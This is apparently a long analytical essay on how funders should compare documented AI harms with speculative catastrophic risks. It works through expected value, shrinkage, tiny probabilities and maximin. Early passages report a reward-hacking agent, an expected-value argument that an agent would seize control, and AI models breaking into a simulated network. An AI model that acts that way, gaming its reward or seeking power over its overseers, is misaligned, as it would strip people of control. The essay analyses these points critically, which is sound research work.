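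Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. For example, one agent that was rewarded when it saw few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. He argues that such errors come from simple systems and that language models interpret instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is the weakest part of his case, because a good answer shows that a model can identify what people consider wrong. That is only modest evidence of how a more capable agent would act over a long task with real power at stake.

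*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best available reply, defending part of the argument. Tarsney agrees that existing theorems assume too much about agents and their surroundings, and uses a more general model, in which an agent picks the option with the highest expected value by its own goals. In this model, power helps with most goals. But we often can't tell which of two options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result may predict little about its behaviour. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

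A small example shows why. Say an agent scores its best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0, and seizing control would give it a 90% chance of bringing about whichever outcome it likes best and a 10% chance of the worst. Seizing control is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

whether the agent wants paperclips or poetry. It will hold back only if staying within human limits is worth more than 0.9 to it. An agent that cares enough about human consent escapes this reasoning, because seizing control rules out the outcome it likes best.

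The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether training reliably produces agents that care in this way. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to prefer shutting itself down to disempowering humanity. Tarsney is unsure how hard reliable alignment will be and how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves. Thorstad's criticism exposes a gap in that argument, which is a good reason to reject any estimate that treats power-seeking as nearly certain in capable systems, but it doesn't show that the argument's conclusion is false.

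Observing present AI systems will not easily settle the disagreement between Thorstad and Tarsney. If the tendency to seek power is strongest when near-total control is within reach, both would expect systems without that opportunity to behave well. Good behaviour from these systems therefore barely favours either view (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

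## Whether firmer evidence means a better remedy

The claim that money does more good where the evidence of harm is firmer is about tractability, and it needs its own evidence. Many people infer it from contrasts like the one between a biased health-care algorithm and an AI takeover. Someone fixing the algorithm can count the patients it misclassifies, change it and count again, but nobody can check a remedy for a takeover against past takeovers.

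### Causes, victims and feedback

The inference is strongest for a harm like the health-care algorithm's. Researchers knew the cause and could find the affected patients in the records. When they changed what the software predicted, the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same scores shrank by 84%, though nobody measured the effect on patients' health. If the gap had shrunk by only 5%, they would have seen that too and could have tried something else.

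El Louadi sets out the inference in a table that rates AI risks by the state of the evidence and by tractability.

| Risk | Evidence | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Documented | High |
| Bias | Measured | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Quantified | Low |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Hypothetical | Near zero |
| Recursive self-improvement | Unobserved | Currently intractable |

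The two speculative risks come last in both columns, which fits the inference. But El Louadi considers the evidence for the other three solid, and their tractability still ranges from high to low, so tractability must depend on something besides evidence. He doesn't explain how he reached the ratings. The "high" for job displacement is especially hard to defend. The impact he lists for it, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a projection, and economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has actually eliminated.

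His better argument is that nobody can design controls for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. That may be true of detailed rules for such a system, but it is less true of measures against the steps that would lead to one. In his own article, he says that standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic alignment failures by orders of magnitude, and he calls today's alignment difficulties highly tractable. If he is right, people can already make measurable progress on an early form of the problem that he rates near zero.

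### From a known harm to lives saved

A remedy can fail even when nobody doubts the harm. People may be wrong about the cause, or know the cause but have no way to remove it. Firms may ignore a remedy that works, or adopt one they would have adopted anyway, in which case funding it made no difference.

Programme A, the invented fund's option for a documented harm, gets its 100 lives from a harm that kills 1,000 people a year and a remedy that prevents 10% of those deaths wherever firms use it. The full calculation is

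lives saved = deaths × share the remedy prevents × share of firms that comply × share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway.

With full compliance and nobody else working on the problem, that gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 1 × 1 = 100. If only one firm in twenty complies, it gives

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 1 = 5.

The cost of saving a life rises from $1 million to $20 million, although the evidence that 1,000 people die each year is as good as before. Programme C, which is aimed at a catastrophe, would save on average 10,000 lives multiplied by the chance of the catastrophe. It would now do more good than A as long as that chance was above 0.05%.

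The figure of 5 assumes that every firm causes an equal share of the deaths. If the complying firms include a large one that causes 40% of the deaths, the programme saves at least 40 lives. But careful firms are probably more likely to comply, and they may already cause fewer deaths, so the true figure could also be below 5. If half the complying firms would have acted without the programme, the figure falls from 5 to 2.5. This last reduction may be larger for well-documented harms, because publicity attracts other funders and lawyers, who are likely to take the cheapest fixes first.

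Programme A's range of 80 to 120 lives did not account for any of this. A fund that thought compliance could be anywhere from 5% to 100% would have to widen the range to between 4 and 120 lives.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, employers that rely on such software to choose or promote people must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and gender. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

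*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a check of how well this worked after five months. The researchers had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

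That 5% isn't a compliance rate, and nobody can calculate one, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. It does only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer with no published audit might have no such software, might give more weight to a recruiter's opinion, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

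Employers also have reasons to keep an audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while publishing an audit that revealed bias could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. Auditors report an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and US officials commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. So the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

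Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's work up to June 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper summarises the results in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but its hotline operators misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

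Better enforcement might still do little for applicants, because the law only requires employers to publish their software's bias and doesn't forbid them from using biased software. The theory is that applicants will then avoid the worst tools and employers will buy fairer ones. The students, who had training and a specific task, often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 or more pages, so ordinary applicants are unlikely to do better. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The law changed that firm's behaviour, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software judge applicants more fairly. Programme A's calculation needs both the rate of compliance and the share of the harm that full compliance would prevent, and both are unknown.

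### Removing intimate deepfakes

For intimate deepfakes (fake nude or sexual images of real people), the remedy is more direct. The Take It Down Act, a US law of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish them without the person's consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty (FTC, 2026), and penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

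An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives some reason to expect that a legal duty will work. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei Li and colleagues generated 50 realistic nude images of people who don't exist, posted them and reported them while posing as the people shown. They filed half the reports under copyright law and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within 25 hours and none of the other 25 in three weeks (Hindi, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, 2026).

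This is a measured effect of changing only the kind of report. If the images were a fair sample, X's true removal rate was probably above 89% for copyright claims and below 11% for reports under its own rule. X evidently could remove such images within about a day but did so only when the law gave it a reason. But copyright is a poor remedy for most victims, because they seldom own the rights to a fake that somebody else made. The new law penalizes platforms that fail to act on a report, and any victim can file one.

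The result may not carry over to other sites. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied copyright claims against intimate images across many web hosts, which removed only 4% of the reported URLs within 48 hours. The sites that victims reported most often were small, and a threat that works on X may have little effect on them.

None of these studies measures removals under the new duty either. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* comes closest in time. Its reporters checked 16 platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report a deepfake on every one except Apple's App Store. It is easy to check that a reporting form exists, but the form protects nobody until someone acts on the reports. Repeating the experiment on X would show whether platforms now act on them. The new experiment would also need a second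 group of legitimate images to detect wrongful removals, because the law punishes platforms for leaving an image up but shields them if they remove one wrongly in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Indicator interviewed, expects platforms to remove too much.

There could also be as many deepfakes as before even if the removal rate is high. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, closed after a service provider dropped it. To estimate what would have happened without these events, the researchers combined ordinary pornographic sections of each forum into a mixture whose activity had matched the deepfake section's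 before the vote, and compared the two after it. As a check, they ran the same test on each ordinary section and ranked all the sections by how sharply activity departed from the forecast.

| Section | Weekly posts compared with the forecast | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
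| Website B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked someone to make a sexual fake, usually of a private person such as a classmate, a coworker or a wife.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved from one site to another, which fits the numbers. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, roughly 130 a week, so the increase on Website A alone would more than replace MrDeepfakes' average output. Their stronger claim, that the bill's passage caused the increases, is doubtful. They can't separate the effect of its passage from the effect of MrDeepfakes' closure, and activity on Website A began to rise in March, before the vote. Better image generators could also have increased the number of deepfakes without affecting ordinary pornography, and in the comparison that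 growth would look like an effect of the law. The data end eight months before the 48-hour duty began, so they can't show whether the duty works, but they give good reason to doubt that a new criminal law and the loss of a major site were enough to reduce the total.

A duty to remove images does little to limit the supply of new ones. The FTC has warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, but its letters concern the companies' lack of a process for removing images. In a letter to Meta dated 18 November 2026 (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026), US senators cite an investigation that linked 444 such apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January. Meta itself had identified just over 3,000. Some of the apps hid what they did from app-store reviewers and revealed it only to people who arrived through an advertisement.

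Europe has the same difficulty without the deadline. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom are women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site. For 26, search engines still listed pages on domains that no longer existed. They point out that European rules rely on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms although most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites. They want regulators to judge success by how many images they prevent from appearing, because counting removals rewards action taken after the harm is done.

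A funder's money may be best spent here on what the law leaves undone. A grant for better reporting forms would have added little by May 2026, when nearly every large platform had one. Victims still have to search for their own images, report them and start again when copies appear elsewhere, as Li told Hindi. Paying people to do that work for them might add more, though someone would have to measure whether it did.

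### Testing remedies for a catastrophe

Remedies for catastrophic risk face the same obstacles. Their supporters can never compare the number of catastrophes before and after a remedy is introduced, but they can often test whether it achieves its immediate aim.

A company that makes DNA for laboratories, for example, can screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences and question or refuse suspicious customers. With the company's agreement, testers could place disguised orders for harmless fragments that its software should flag, count how many get through, and repeat the test after an improvement. That would be as clean a measurement as Li's experiment on X.

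Turning it into lives saved takes several more figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the chance of the catastrophe comes from attackers who need to buy DNA, that better screening halves the dangerous orders that get through, that 10% of the attackers whom it stops give up for good, and that half of the improvement would not have happened without the fund. The chance of the catastrophe then falls by

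0.04 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001,

which is Programme C's one part in a thousand. Test orders could establish the second figure. The fund could learn something about the fourth from companies' plans and budgets. The first and third are guesses about people who may not exist yet. If only 1% of blocked attackers gave up, C would save 10 lives at the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and if half did, it would save 500.

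Partial compliance also does less good when the person causing the harm can choose where to go. If one employer in twenty fixes its hiring software, that employer's applicants benefit whatever the other nineteen do. But if 19 of 20 DNA suppliers screened perfectly, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 5% chance of success, and one who knew which supplier didn't screen would succeed every time. Screening would still stop careless attackers and delay others. Restrictions on deepfake sites have the same weakness, since people who lose one site can go to another, so the problem has little to do with whether the harm is documented.

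Security requirements, such as a rule that AI companies protect their most capable models from theft, can also be tested. The UK AI Security Institute could repeat its test on the simulated company network with the missing Windows protection turned on, and then again with active defenders. If the two OpenAI models that had always broken in then succeeded in only three of twelve runs, the institute would have measured how much those defences help against those models. It would need to repeat the test regularly as attackers improve, and the results would not show how likely a thief is to use a stolen model for mass killing.

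There is less evidence on whether governments could get companies to adopt such measures. In early 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy, over three rounds, about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the experts weren't very hopeful about any of them and became more doubtful about the feasibility of most as the rounds went on. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

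This ranking reflects the opinions of a small panel that answered before the leading models of 2026 existed. The experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a measure that would work well could still rank low because Congress would never pass it. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend steps that don't need the federal government, and suggest legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws. That protection would be easy to evaluate by counting the serious flaws that researchers report and companies fix.

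The evidence from present harms partly supports the panel. New York's experience suggests that mandatory audits can fail, at least where firms decide whether the rule applies to them and officials barely check. But voluntary standards can fail too. X had a rule against these images and removed none of the 25 that Li's team reported under it. Voluntary standards could work better for the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies make it. A standard that all of them kept would cover most of the danger for a while, though less as downloadable models caught up.

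### When the inference holds

Firm evidence of a harm points to a better remedy when a few identifiable people control the cause, they have a reason to act, and someone independent can measure the injury before and after. The health-care algorithm came close to meeting these conditions, because it had one manufacturer, one wrong prediction target, and records that showed the effect of changing that target. The inference fails when the evidence establishes only that the harm exists, as with hiring software whose users nobody can list, or when whoever causes the harm can easily move, as with deepfakes. A remedy for a catastrophe may then be easier to enforce, particularly if it applies to a few companies that governments can already identify.

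Documented harms still have one advantage, which is that a funder can discover failure and respond to it. Students could see within five months that New York's law had produced few public audits. If Programme A's managers learned that only 5% of firms were complying and raised that to 60%, the programme would save 60 lives a year instead of 5, and they could confirm this from death records. Programme C's managers could find out from test orders that screening had failed. But even if screening stopped every test order, they wouldn't know whether they had saved 10 expected lives or 500.

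## Comparing the two by expected value

Suppose the fund has dealt with its doubts about compliance and attackers, and its best estimate for each programme is again 100 lives for $100 million. Expected value then gives no reason to prefer either. It gives no extra weight to Programme A's firmer evidence or to the larger disaster that Programme C addresses.

The width of C's range doesn't matter either, because the calculation averages over it. Say the advisers put 40% of their confidence in the lowest chance of catastrophe, 50% in the middle one and 10% in the highest:

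0.4 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.004%.

C still saves about 100 lives, and half of that total comes from the 10% of confidence placed in the highest figure. Expected value requires an average weighted by confidence. Someone who instead took 0.22% as the middle of the range, because it is about 22 times the lowest figure and a twenty-second of the highest, would credit C with only 22 lives.

Always choosing the higher expected value saves the most lives over a long run of unrelated decisions. This is a weaker reason to accept C, because its payoff depends on a single event. Some other decision rules give extra weight to certainty or to the worst case. But even under expected value, weak evidence can count against a programme if it shows that the estimate of 100 was too high.

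### Why a rough estimate should shrink

The best-known version of this argument is *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, a 2011 post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives. Someone who took that guess literally would leave the child to drown. Karnofsky also worried that if donors followed the highest estimate, charities would do best to announce a large number and not explain how they reached it.

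A beer-rating site has a simple remedy. BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews then gets

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97,

while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. The site isn't punishing the first beer for being obscure. Three perfect scores are more often luck than proof of a perfect beer, so 3.97 is a better guess at what the next drinkers will think.

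Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. It pulls an estimate towards a *prior*, which is what someone would have expected before seeing the estimate, and it pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula is

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (raw estimate − prior mean)

w = prior SD² / (prior SD² + error SD²),

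where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose that programmes like these save 20 lives on average for $100 million, with a standard deviation of 40. An error of 10 roughly fits Programme A's original range of 80 to 120. Then w is 1,600/1,700 = 0.94, and the raw estimate of 100 becomes

20 + 0.94 × 80 = 95.

For Programme C, an error of 200 would be more realistic. Now w is 1,600/41,600 = 0.038, and the same raw estimate becomes

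20 + 0.038 × 80 = 23.

A is now well ahead, and C would need a raw estimate of nearly 2,000 lives to match it. But the adjustment also raises low estimates, so it is not a bonus for certainty. A rough estimate of 5 lives would rise to about 19. In a comment under the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates but noted that this was a criticism of using raw numbers, not of maximising expected value.

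### How much depends on the prior

The fund would need a reference class to set the 20 and the 40, and GiveWell admits that nobody knows the right one. It could be similar charities, all charities or all attempts to do good. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice can change the answer. He took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100, and assumed that it came from the top 5% of programmes. A typical programme would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, or about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

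The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Under a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that a very high estimate is almost certainly a mistake. A *heavy-tailed* distribution makes extreme values more likely. The table shows two rough estimates, each with an error of 200, adjusted using three priors with a mean of 20.

| Prior | Raw estimate of 100 becomes | Raw estimate of 1,000 becomes |
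|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD 40 | 23 | 58 |
| Normal, SD 200 | 60 | 510 |
| Heavy-tailed: SD 40 for 99% of programmes, SD 1,000 for the rest | 23 | 955 |

With the heavy-tailed prior, an estimate of 100 probably comes from an ordinary programme that was overestimated by chance. An ordinary programme would hardly ever produce an estimate of 1,000, so an estimate that high probably comes from a rare, exceptional programme.

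*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern in experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Most new features barely changed anything, while a few outliers accounted for a large share of the gains. Small measured effects should therefore be shrunk a great deal and outliers very little, and wrongly assuming a bell curve can badly bias the estimates.

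Ord thought the bell curve was wrong for extreme cases such as catastrophes, and Karnofsky replied that it was a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought. The Bing results support Ord's view of the prior but don't settle what to do with C. A typical Bing experiment had about 20 million users, so its analysts knew how large their errors were likely to be. C's estimate is the product of several guesses, so if one is 100 times too high, the estimate is too. When errors can be that large, an extremely high estimate may again be more likely to be wrong than right.

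So shrinkage is a good reason to distrust a high, poorly supported estimate, but the fund can't use it to determine whether C is worth 23 lives or 90. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for Karnofsky and later co-founded Anthropic, commented on the post that the formula was meant to show that raw estimates mislead, and that it would be much harder to use for precise calculations. He added that he didn't expect ever to face a practical choice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that reduces poverty.

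Another danger is adjusting an estimate twice for the same reason. If a forecaster has already cut a probability from 5% to 1% because most predictions of disaster fail, that is not a reason to cut it again. In the rest of the fund's example, 100 lives is the advisers' estimate for each programme after all such adjustments.

### A calculation for a whole country

The economist Charles Jones applied expected value to a much larger budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use for the value of a life when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

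1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

a person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. Jones takes the development of AI as given and, in his main results, counts only people who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on longtermism.

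How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best level was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

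The effectiveness figures are assumptions. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value in between equally likely. The 65.1% is therefore a share of the scenarios Jones chose to include, and a more pessimistic choice would have lowered it. He reports that the baseline answer falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

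The baseline answer also looks too high on Jones's own figures, at least in the March 2025 version. A year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth

0.25% × $10,000,000 = $25,000.

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 60% of a year's GDP. The first dollars spent return more than the average, but still only about 41 cents each. The model seems to treat ten years of spending as if it cost only one year's consumption. With the full cost included, the best spending level in the baseline case is zero. It becomes positive if the risk is above roughly 2.5%, or if spending is about two and a half times as effective.

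A large budget could still be reasonable, since many experts put the risk above 2.5% and the best projects could be far more effective than Jones assumes. In his baseline, the first $100 million of American spending would cut the risk by about one part in 830,000. Programme C cuts it by one part in 1,000, which makes it more than 800 times as effective. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, C would save about 0.12 lives on average instead of 100. Neither effectiveness figure was measured, and the two differ by a larger factor than the lowest and highest estimates of the probability of C's catastrophe.

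Two economists who discussed the paper had related doubts. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks what the investment would consist of, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Their cost might then be mostly lost benefits, which don't appear in a safety budget. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the proposed spending with what the United States has paid for defence against asteroids. By her rough calculation, that spending implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. Engineers also know much more about deflecting an asteroid than about controlling a future AI system. The comparison shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may be too little, partly because each country benefits from what the others spend.

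### When a small chance becomes Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, see the same reasoning behind some calls to put AI risk first. By this reasoning, extinction is an almost unlimited loss because it prevents every future life, so no probability is too small to make it the top priority.

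That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the probability hardly matters, and GiveWell reports meeting many people who argued this way about extinction. It doesn't apply to Programme C, where the stakes are finite and a lower probability reduces the expected value in proportion.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Chance that C prevents it | Expected lives saved by C | Deaths at which C would tie with A |
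|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 100 trillion |

At 1%, the danger is more than three times the Covid mortality risk that Jones cites, and acting on that risk was not widely considered eccentric. At 0.01%, Programme A is 100 times better than C. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, it would have to kill 100 trillion people for C to match A. That is more than 12,000 times the world's population, so the total would have to include people who haven't been born. The comparison with Pascal becomes apt somewhere between the last two rows, where the case for C starts to depend almost entirely on the size of the imagined loss rather than on evidence that it might happen.

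Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints does apply at 1%. With billions of lives at stake, even a risk that low would seem to justify enormous spending or a halt to AI development. But the complaint stems from their doubts about the evidence for such numbers and has little to do with how small the numbers are.

Shrinkage offers one way out of the extreme cases. The philosophers' version is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. Giving the threat a 0.01% chance of being true doesn't help, because the stranger can always name a bigger number. Karnofsky supposes instead that your actions normally have a value of around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the stranger's claim of X has an error as large as X itself. The formula then gives

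adjusted value = X/(X² + 1).

After adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a bigger claimed threat carries less weight. This result depends on assuming a bell curve. With a heavy enough tail, the adjusted value can keep rising with the claim.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A more drastic answer is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* collects several proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and reasonable people don't worry about that. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right threshold varies from person to person.

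A 1% chance of catastrophe is well above all three thresholds. Programme C's chance of making the difference, 1 in 100,000, is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. So the fund would have to decide whether the rule applies to the chance of catastrophe or to the chance that its own money makes the difference, and then choose between two thresholds with equally weak justifications.

An even more awkward problem is that the size of a probability depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Chevalier cites a 1 in 700,000 chance each year of an asteroid impact that could cause civilisation to collapse. By Buffon's threshold, a government should ignore the risk over one year but take it seriously over a century, when the chance is about 1 in 7,000, even though the yearly risk is the same. The simple rule also allows someone to dismiss AI risk by dividing it up. Kosonen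 points out that the chance of a catastrophe in one particular hour of one particular day may be tiny even when the total risk is high, and that ignoring a high risk for that reason would be mad.

Applying the threshold to each donor's own effect causes another problem. Suppose 1,000 funds like this one could each remove a thousandth of the risk, with effects that add up. Together they could eliminate a 1% chance of 10 million deaths. If each dismissed its own 1 in 100,000 chance of success as negligible, none would act. Kosonen makes the same argument with a set of asteroid defences that are very likely to succeed together, although each is unlikely to hit. A rule that took the other funds into account would avoid this mistake, but it would no longer give this fund a reason to ignore C.

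Rejecting the threshold also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an extremely long life, and he dies that night.

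Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any sure benefit for a minute chance of a large enough one. A timid theory implies that we should sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight drop in probability. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. That is a real drawback, but the fund doesn't have to accept recklessness to support Programme C, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10 million people is much less extreme than the devil's last ticket.

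Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose an answer that keeps expected value. For every stranger who might harm millions if you refuse to pay, there could be another who would harm millions because you paid. If you have no more reason to believe in one than in the other, the two possibilities cancel out. The same test is useful for AI, because a safety grant might prevent a catastrophe but might also help a company build a dangerous system sooner. If the fund knows nothing about which is more likely, C's expected value is zero, however many lives are at stake. If it has evidence that the money is more likely to help, such as a test showing that a safeguard stops attacks without making the model more capable, the possibilities no longer cancel and the size of the catastrophe affects C's expected value again.

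## Judging by the worst case: maximin, regret and precaution

Calculating expected value requires a probability, and the fund's advisers can't agree on one within the range of 0.01% to 5%. Some decision rules avoid this problem by comparing the worst outcome of each option, or the worst mistake the fund could make by choosing it. Whether these rules favour preventing a catastrophe depends on the rule and on what the money can achieve.

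### Maximin applied literally

*Maximin* is the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson uses it to argue for regulating AI now. He thinks the rule suits any new technology with uncertain costs and benefits and a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and he considers AI a prime example. He argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits. He called California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

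Maximin favours Programme A when the fund applies it to its two programmes. If the catastrophe happens, 10 million people die whichever programme the fund chose. Programme A will still have saved at least 80 others, while Programme C will have saved nobody, because it only makes the catastrophe slightly less likely. A's worst outcome is therefore better by 80 lives. Maximin would favour A even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, when C would save 5,000 lives on average.

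Tokson's argument fails at the same point. Reducing a risk means making it less probable, but maximin ignores probability. The rule favors a measure only if it removes the worst outcome, and safety requirements like those in SB 1047 would at best have made a catastrophe less likely. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) raises this problem for pandemics. No policy can rule out a disastrous pandemic, so maximin gives officials no guidance on which policy to choose.

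When a measure can remove the worst outcome, maximin errs in the opposite direction, favouring the measure however unlikely that outcome is. If $100 million could make the catastrophe impossible, maximin would choose that over Programme A even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion and preventing it would save a hundredth of a life on average. In Phillips-Robins's example, maximin would keep a heart drug off the market because of a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious flaw, even though the drug would probably save thousands of lives.

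Tokson doesn't fully follow maximin. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh AI's harms, a reasonable view that maximin doesn't allow. His argument therefore supports only the more modest claim that uncertainty alone is no reason to leave AI unregulated.

### When maximin is reasonable

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for every decision. The political philosopher John Rawls called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, in which the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) sets out his account. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle from Rawls's conditions and added that the threat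 must be realistic. In his example, one option either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for another $50.

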